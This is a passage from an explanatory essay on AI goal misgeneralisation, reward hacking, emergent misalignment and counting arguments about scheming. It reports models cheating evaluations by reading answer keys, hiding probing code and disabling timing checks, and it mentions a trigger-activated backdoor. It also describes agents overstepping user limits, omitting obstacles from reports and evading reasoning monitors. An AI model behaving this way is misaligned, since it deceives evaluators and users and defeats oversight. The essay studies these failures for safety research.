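| Fluent and cheerful | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Fluent and obscene | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 10 | −12 | 12 | −8 |

When the scoring works as intended, cheerful text scores highest. If only the total score is reversed, gibberish scores highest, and the model loses its fluency along with its target. In the actual training run, the penalty for unnatural text was reversed too, so fluent, obscene text scored highest. The researchers had told the labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only when it had finished. They later suggested that labellers should be able to stop a training run, as workers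 on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

The model had missed its target about as badly as it could and still wrote natural English, so such a failure doesn't have to destroy ability. But the episode also partly supports Kruel. The simpler bug would probably have produced the useless output he expected, and it took a second reversal to produce output that was competent and bad. The model stayed fluent because GPT-2 had learned English before this training began, and the researchers had added a term specifically to preserve it. Developers of later language models, including those behind ChatGPT, also build most of the ability first, so an error in the later training has a good chance of leaving most of it intact.

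### CoinRun

GPT-2 had the wrong target because its reward was wrong, but the game-playing agent that headed for the right-hand side of a level instead of the coin had a correct reward. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2021) described this agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns the reward.

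They trained the agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right end. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into it by accident, but often went straight past it to the end of the level.

During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had led to the same actions and the same rewards, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. They contrast it with an ordinary failure to generalise, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings bumps into walls or stops moving.

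"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes a formal test to distinguish systems that pursue the wrong goal from those that have merely broken. A system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and behaves more like an agent pursuing some goal than like a simple device reacting to its inputs. The second condition rules out broken systems, but it is hard to apply precisely because someone has to decide which goals and devices to compare. In the video game CoinRun, the answer is fairly obvious from watching the agent play.

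Another game in the paper bears on Bensinger's claim that some things are useful for almost any goal. The agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it could never use, because it had learned to pursue the keys themselves, which were useful only for opening chests.

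The CoinRun failure is fairly easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, and about 2 per cent was enough to make the agent miss it much less often. In those levels, pursuing the wrong goal no longer reliably earned the reward, so training favoured the right one. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which two goals the agent might confuse because they had set up the confusion themselves. OpenAI's developers would have needed to think of sycophancy before they could add examples where the sycophantic answer wasn't the helpful one.

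Loosemore could fairly object that these examples don't address his argument, which was about a system clever enough to know that its behaviour was absurd. The CoinRun agent did not understand what a coin is for, and GPT-2 understood very little about people.

### Insecure code

GPT-4o is a much better test of that claim because it can discuss human values at length. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples referred to ethics, politics or AI.

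The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests. It also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. On eight questions the researchers had picked out, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, here meaning clearly hostile or harmful to people, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to the model's general behaviour.

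A model trained on secure answers to the same kind of request did not become misaligned, and neither did a model trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class about security. The requested code was just as flawed, so flawed code alone can't explain the misalignment. It seems to matter that the assistant was doing something harmful to a user who trusted it.

In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present but almost never without it, so someone who tested it without knowing about the marker would probably have found nothing wrong.

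The effect has turned up in many other models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models from several companies on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Some of these models had only half a billion parameters. A later paper by Betley's group, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

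The evidence about abilities is more mixed than for CoinRun. Betley and colleagues used another model to score each answer for coherence and excluded those that scored too low, so their percentages describe only the coherent answers. Turner and colleagues found that an openly available Qwen model trained on the insecure code gave incoherent answers about a third of the time and misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time. That resembles the general breakage Kruel predicted, but the loss of coherence depended on the dataset and model. Models that Turner and colleagues trained on the bad advice gave up to 40 per cent misaligned answers while remaining coherent 99 per cent of the time. These models had clearly not broken down generally, though a model could still write sensible paragraphs after losing some skill at harder tasks.

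Another experiment comes even closer to meeting Loosemore's challenge to his opponents, which was to prove that an AI could be dangerous and yet too stupid to understand that its own behaviour was crazy. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues (2025) asked models about habits they had acquired in training but had never seen described. A model trained to write insecure code described its code as insecure. Training had left it able to recognise the fault while still producing it, a combination Loosemore had regarded as barely intelligible.

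It is less clear whether these models have a target in the full sense. A system that aimed to harm people would presumably do so more often than one time in five, and would not announce that AI should enslave humanity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, offer a more modest explanation. They looked inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity that was strongest on text from morally dubious characters. Bad training data made this pattern more active. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during its first stage of training, and the insecure code shifted it towards the morally dubious ones. This changed what the model used its abilities for, even if it fell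 well short of giving the model a settled plan.

### How hard the change is to undo

The OpenAI team also took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers on their tests fell to zero. Harmless examples from a different subject also helped. The model had apparently stayed close to its earlier good behaviour, since a small amount of ordinary data restored it.

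This weakens the argument from emergent misalignment that a wrong target will be permanent. Ziegler and colleagues could also fix their bug once they woke up, and a little variety in the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. In all these cases, people had noticed the fault and the system did not resist correction. Bensinger was worried about an AI that would resist, and none of these experiments tested one.

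These examples also don't show how often such failures occur on their own. Ziegler's bug needed two reversals, Langosco and colleagues designed their levels to mislead the agent, and Betley and colleagues chose training data that few developers would use on purpose. Other researchers have found that models often fail incoherently, with no steady target. Kruel could accept all these results and still argue that competent pursuit of a wrong target is the exception.

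A later experiment at Anthropic started from a more ordinary fault, reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to attempt sabotage, including of the code for the research project itself. The company's standard safety training, which mostly used conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of situations was more effective.

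## Telling a wrong target from a lack of ability

When a software-controlled racket misses a tennis ball, the software may have miscalculated or may have been avoiding the ball, and a spectator can't tell which from one miss. AI evaluators often face the same question. If a model writes a program that doesn't work, it may have tried to write a working one and failed, or it may have succeeded at something else, such as getting a broken program past the tests. Kruel expected plain failure to be far more common than skilful pursuit of the wrong target, but checking this requires a way to tell the two apart.

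### Tests that separate the two

The simplest test is to repeat the task. If the racket's motor is unreliable, the racket will miss on different sides and sometimes hit the ball. If the software is avoiding the ball, the racket will end up well clear of it every time. But a consistent error doesn't prove that the target is wrong, because software with the wrong value for gravity would also miss in a consistent way.

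An evaluator can also change the situation so that the intended aim and the suspected one call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues did this when they moved the coin in CoinRun. An evaluator who suspects a model of cheating can close a loophole or make it easier to find. If the model cheats only when cheating could raise its score, the cheating is unlikely to be a random mistake.

Rewording a request may reveal an ability that the first wording did not. If a model writes flawed code in reply to one wording and sound code in reply to another, it could already write sound code when it gave the flawed answer. A success shows that the model can do the task, but repeated failure may only mean that nobody has found the right way to ask.

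Finally, the evaluator can ask a language model whether it did what the user wanted. If the model answers no, it probably understood the request, but this doesn't show that the user's wishes influenced it while it was working. A yes is harder to interpret, since the model may be mistaken or may be giving the answer that its training rewarded.

The proposal for a Genie coefficient on Schneier on Security builds some of these tests into a benchmark. The benchmark would not count it as genie behaviour if an AI supplied the second quarter's figures when asked for the third quarter's, because that is simply a failure. Each task would contain a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would be impossible to do honestly, so any apparent success would have to come from cheating.

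### Whether models that cheat know it

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported several such tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most of its examples come from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and METR's scoring code compared the output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched for the answer the scoring code had already worked out and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off a step needed to time the program properly, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

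METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its cheating had been in line with what the user wanted. So METR found that models often, but not always, recognise that the user would object.

METR contrasts this with an older system that played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. That system had no general knowledge of what people wanted from the game, so it could not have known that it was exploiting the scoring. Loosemore had doubted that a machine could be clever enough to be dangerous and still miss something so obvious about what people want. On the graphics task, o3 could say what the user wanted when asked, but it still cheated, which is what Bensinger had warned about.

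o3 may still have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were allowed. To test this, METR added four instructions to one of its tasks and ran the model 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When told that its work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR thought o3 probably recognised this story as contrived, so the result doesn't show how it would behave if it believed the stakes were real.

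Wording may matter more for other models and tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios and found that the amount of cheating varied strongly with the prompt. If a clearer request stops the cheating, the earlier request may have been ambiguous, or the model may have known what the user meant but acted on it only when the prompt explicitly prohibited cheating.

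How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, METR found cheating in only 0.7 per cent of runs by an early version of o3, which could pass for an occasional lapse. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks METR found it in every run. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software that let the model act was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to read the scoring function.

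Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. But the testers had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing this.

Some runs remained ambiguous even after METR's staff had read them. In one task, o3 often assumed it could find stored answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none there. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, although the model was also plainly mistaken. Another task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. The models may have learned that breaking the rule raised their score, or forgotten the rule. METR could not tell which, so it left this task out of its count.

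### Three answers from one set of runs

METR (2026) had a more serious version of this problem in June, when it wanted to estimate the 50% time horizon of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. It is not a measure of how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks and comparing its results with how long each task takes a person. There are over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

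METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

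METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated how its results would change if it discarded them or counted them as successes. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures, 50 per cent if they are discarded and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Its 50% time horizon is therefore below, at or above 16 hours, respectively.

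| Treatment of cheating runs | Invented model's successes on 16-hour tasks | Estimated horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 3 of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The real estimates differ much more than those in the example because they depend on a few long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative tasks. This explains the implausible upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. If a model seems to succeed more than half the time even on the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to tasks longer than any the model has attempted. The 270-hour estimate is well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

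Each rule also makes a different assumption about the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure gives a rough idea of how long a task users could hand over and expect the model to do honestly, but the model may have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have, since finding a hidden answer is different from working it out. Discarding the runs where it cheated assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the runs where it worked honestly, but it may have cheated because it was stuck.

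METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

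In principle, a system can pursue the wrong target and keep its abilities. But a test reliably measures ability only if the system is trying to do the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol pursued high scores instead often enough that METR could no longer say how able it was.

### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Cheating is only one way for a model to go wrong, and evaluators can measure how consistent errors are without deciding what caused them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing an unintended goal or by being "a hot mess", whose actions serve no goal at all. They used a standard formula from statistics:

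error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers then defined what they call error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias. Its variance is 9, so its error is also 9, but its incoherence is 1. A model that answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its error is 13 and its incoherence is about 0.31.

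Hägele and colleagues applied a version of the formula to the probabilities that models gave each option in multiple-choice questions. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The researchers also used SWE-bench, in which models repair real software, and a set of questions about AI risk. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, which were current in the summer of 2025.

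In every model and task the researchers measured, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much less consistent. For most models, a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more coherent.

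The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were about as inconsistent or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. In a blog post about the paper, they call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, and regard the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding.

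They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably, the reverse of the order Bensinger expected. But every training example came from a program that already had the correct objective, so the experiment didn't test most of what makes the right target hard to convey.

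*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by the LessWrong writer RobertM, questioned the measure because a consistent error can come from a lack of ability as easily as from an unwanted aim. The smaller models in the imitation experiment strayed from the correct path because they could not follow it, not because they had a different target.

RobertM also objected to measuring incoherence as a share of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever made a significant mistake. If such a model had a harmful target, its high incoherence score would be no reason to think it safe. A rock would be perfectly coherent by the same measure. Someone replying on the researchers' behalf agreed with some of the criticism, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and said that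 they were revising the paper and the blog post.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* challenges the finding about long reasoning. A long argument can make more of a question's possible answers look plausible than a short one, so the scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. The objection is reasonable for the multiple-choice results, but it is less clear that it explains the similar pattern in software repair.

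The paper gives Kruel some support in the 2013 dispute on how often different failures occur. He expected faulty AI to malfunction generally, and on long tasks these models' errors looked more like malfunction than like steady pursuit of an unwanted goal. But the evidence has little bearing on what happens when developers reward the wrong thing, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined correct answers and believed that the training objectives for them were not meaningfully wrong.

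Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. As models become more capable, variance and the first kind of bias should shrink, but a mistake in the objective would remain. The researchers worry that it would then account for most of the error. They agree with Bensinger about this kind of mistake, which OpenAI made when it rewarded GPT-4o for approval.

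### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model had improved at complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. But it was worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and its accounts of what it had done were less reliable.

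*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Rewarding a model for pushing through obstacles may also teach it to push through limits the user meant to impose, but penalising it too heavily for overstepping could make it give up too soon. The proposal for a Genie coefficient also warned about this, because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on a test that counted only unwanted actions.

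OpenAI has not shown that GPT-6.1 Astra's target was wrong. A model might overstep because it fails to recognise a limit, and it might leave an action out of its report because it has lost track of what it did. But Astra had become better at finishing tasks, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain its behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause, keep the same base model, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Kruel could point out that the developers caught this fault before release, as he had predicted. Bensinger could answer that the newer model was more capable but worse in the respect that mattered to him.

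An earlier test gave much more encouraging results. After its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built an evaluation around difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1, never did. Impossible tasks are useful here because even a more capable model can't complete them without cheating. But OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

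OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company considers the model its most capable for complex professional work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can recognise a test, repeating or rewording the test may show only how the model behaves when someone is checking.

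METR had raised a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. That model misbehaved openly, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

By late 2026, some models cheated much less. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tested several on the CheatBench benchmark. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78 per cent for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create the benchmark, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. The security company Gray Swan also found large differences between models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation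 systems less often*. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent.

Gray Swan's rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1 per cent, less than half the CheatBench figure. A cheating rate therefore depends on the tasks used, and isn't a general measure of a model's target. Some of the difference between models may also come from ability, since a model that can solve a problem honestly has less reason to look for a loophole. Even so, the low rates are hard to reconcile with the view that more capable models must cheat more.

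METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models may have been unable to design a good evaluation, or their training may have rewarded work that merely looked good. An evaluator can find in the code that a model stole an answer key, but a poor evaluation design doesn't show which of these causes produced it.

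## How much information it takes to single out the right target

An AI can end up with some target without anyone specifying it, but giving it a particular target takes information. Similarly, a taxi passenger needs to give an address only if they want to go somewhere in particular, and the address needs more detail in a large city than in a village. Bensinger's claim depends partly on how much information it takes to specify the right target, and how much of that information the AI already has.

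### Description length

The description length of something is the length of the shortest instructions from which a computer could reproduce it exactly. Computer scientists measure it in bits, and one bit answers one yes-or-no question. The pattern of a chessboard has a short description, because "alternate black and white" determines the colour of all 64 squares. If someone coloured the squares by tossing a coin, the shortest description would usually be a list of all 64 results.

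Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are complex in this sense, so that no short description would capture them. His *Magical Categories* replied to the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who had suggested in 2001 that simple machines could learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Under Hibbard's plan, designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected with his example of the molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought the example absurd, since a superintelligence could surely make a distinction that is trivial for people.

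Yudkowsky answered that people find the distinction trivial because they know what they want the concept for. Someone sorting paintings would agree that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. He thinks people underestimate how complicated such concepts are because they apply them without noticing the values involved. New technology can also raise cases that nobody had to consider before. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long dispute. Labelled examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether ending her life support was murder, because the people labelling them would never have had to consider life support.

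These examples make it plausible that human values have a long description, but nobody has measured its length. The length also depends on what the recipient already knows. "Make a Victoria sponge" is enough for a baker but useless to someone who has never seen a cake. Similarly, a system that already understands people might need only a phrase to identify a target that would take a very long description to explain to a blank computer.

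### Twenty yes-or-no features

Suppose designers want an AI to plan the days in a care home, and there are twenty things that might count as faults, such as a missed meal, a cold room, or moving a resident without asking. A target is defined by which of these count, and the AI tries to plan days with as few of those faults as possible. If each can be counted or ignored independently of the others, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible targets. Singling out one of them takes 20 bits of information, one for each possible fault, whereas designers who would accept any target don't need to specify anything.

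Training cases narrow down the candidates. Here they are records of past days, each with the correct number of faults. If a missed meal was the only thing that went wrong on some day, the record for that day shows whether missed meals count, which halves the number of candidates. If the records settle fifteen of the twenty features, 2^5 = 32 candidates remain. All 32 give the correct number for every record, so they would all look perfect in a test that used similar records.

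One of the five unsettled features might be whether staff sedate residents to keep them quiet. If the records come from a home that never did this, a target that counts sedation as a fault and a target that ignores it give every record the same score, so the records can't show which of the two the AI has learned. Ten thousand more records from the same home wouldn't help, but a single day of sedation, correctly labelled, would distinguish the two targets. To include such a day, the designers would have to realise that the AI might consider sedating people.

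If only one of the 32 candidates is acceptable, a blind choice has about a 3 per cent chance of being right. But the designers may not need one exact target. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human values are a region of possible values, not a single point. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If reasonable people disagree about whether two of the five unsettled features are faults, four candidates are acceptable and a blind choice has a 12.5 per cent chance of being right. Grace says the size of the acceptable region for a real AI is unknown.

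Real learning problems have far more candidates. In Yudkowsky's example, a black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner with no tendency to favour some concepts over others would have to see every possible image with its label to identify the right one. Real systems learn from far fewer images, so Yudkowsky concludes that learning depends almost entirely on such tendencies, which researchers call inductive bias.

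An inductive bias can also favour the wrong concept. Yudkowsky retells a story, which may be untrue and whose source he could not trace, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified 100 photographs outside its training set, but failed when the Pentagon tried it. All the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

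### The counting argument

If many targets fit the training and few of them are acceptable, one might conclude that the AI will probably get an unacceptable one. This is called a counting argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined one in a 2023 report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so it can pursue other goals later. A system that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would help with nearly all of them. There seem to be many more ways to be a schemer, so training seems likely to produce one.

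If a care-home AI were capable of scheming, it could have any of the million targets, or one unrelated to care, and still give the answers its designers wanted, so the records would no longer rule out any targets.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed this reasoning in 2024, in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They pointed out that a similar argument predicts that neural networks will memorise their training examples and learn nothing general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to answer every pair while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them get most of the other sums wrong. Yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

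Networks can learn the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These networks' internal settings were usually close to those of networks that generalised well, but ordinary training did not produce the bad settings.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat all possibilities as equally likely unless they have reason to favour some. The rule's results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If every final position of a die were equally likely, the die would often come to rest balanced on a corner.

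*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same criticism using Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random. It is 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. All three methods are reasonable, so the question has no answer until someone says how to choose the chord. The share of possible AI goals that are good for people likewise depends on how one samples the goals.

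A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any sampling method not designed to favour them. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Most possible sets of DNA that would produce something as clever as a mouse would produce a legless blob, but evolution has produced plenty of clever animals with legs. This is a good reason not to treat a small share as a small probability. But evolution favoured legs because they helped animals survive, and people disagree about whether training favours friendly goals in a comparable way. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the less the sampling method resembles how developers train AI.

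Carlsmith defended a vaguer counting argument instead of the strict one that Belrose and Pope criticised. In his version, so many goals could lead to scheming that the possibility deserves substantial weight until there is better evidence. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knew nothing about his tastes could sensibly guess that he ate Chinese food. The guess would still be sensible if Bob had played golf the week before, even though the town had far more cinemas than golf courses. But it would be much less sensible if he had once crossed another city full of Chinese restaurants to eat Mexican food. Likewise, Carlsmith holds that networks' success at addition is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes them learn addition also makes them favour the right goals.

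Belrose and Pope also object that there may be no fact about which target a system "really" has beyond how it behaves. A frog that snaps at flies could equally be snapping at small black dots. They argue that evolution didn't have to settle which, since it only had to produce frogs that behaved well in situations they were likely to meet. This is reasonable as long as those situations stay the same. But people now have contraception, and one critic pointed out that South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Systems with either of the two care-home targets would also behave identically until sedatives became available.

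### What a learner's preferences do to the count

In the care-home example, the records leave five features unsettled, so there are 32 candidates whatever the learner's inductive bias. If that bias gives the learner a 50 per cent chance of getting each feature right, it has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. At 90 per cent per feature, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is only 1 in 100,000. A helpful bias in effect supplies some of the information missing from the records, while a harmful one makes the shortage worse.

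The most discussed bias is towards simplicity. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied to Belrose and Pope that a counting argument can predict that networks will learn to add, if it counts networks rather than possible sets of answers. For example, if a network has 30 on-off switches and a general rule for addition fixes 10 of them, the other 20 can be set in 1,048,576 ways. If storing the training answers in a table fixes 15 switches, the other 15 can be set in 32,768 ways. Networks that can add then outnumber those that have only memorised the answers by 32 to 1, because the simpler solution leaves more of the network free to vary.

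This answers the addition example well, but it makes simplicity more important to the argument about targets. In the addition example, the simplest rule that fits the training cases is also the one people want. But if Yudkowsky is right about human values, the right target is more complicated than many others that fit. A target that ignores sedation may well have a shorter description than one that counts unnecessary sedation as a fault but allows sedation when a resident is in distress.

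One commenter asked what counting possibilities contributes once some get more weight than others. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone who guesses 0.6 will be close. The commenter also mentioned the CoinRun agent, which learned to fetch the coin once its training included a little variety, though a vast number of stranger goals would have fitted the same levels. Another participant replied that most of the goals that do well in training would still be unwanted under any reasonable weighting. The first commenter answered that the same reasoning seems to rule out image recognition and AI assistants, which work.

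The participants could not settle this by argument, because it depends on which biases real networks have. Belrose and Pope suggest that networks prefer functions whose output changes gradually with the input, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed that it could escape. They also argue that networks are poorly suited to the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs. They therefore put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent, which is very confident given that they only sketch the evidence. That evidence has less bearing on ordinary mistakes about the target, because an AI that had learned to ignore sedation would not need to plan a deception or change its behaviour suddenly.

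### Whether human writing supplies the missing information

During pretraining on human writing, a language model learns a great deal about what people value, before developers start teaching it how to behave. Many people therefore think that developers no longer have to convey human values and only have to point to something the model already knows.

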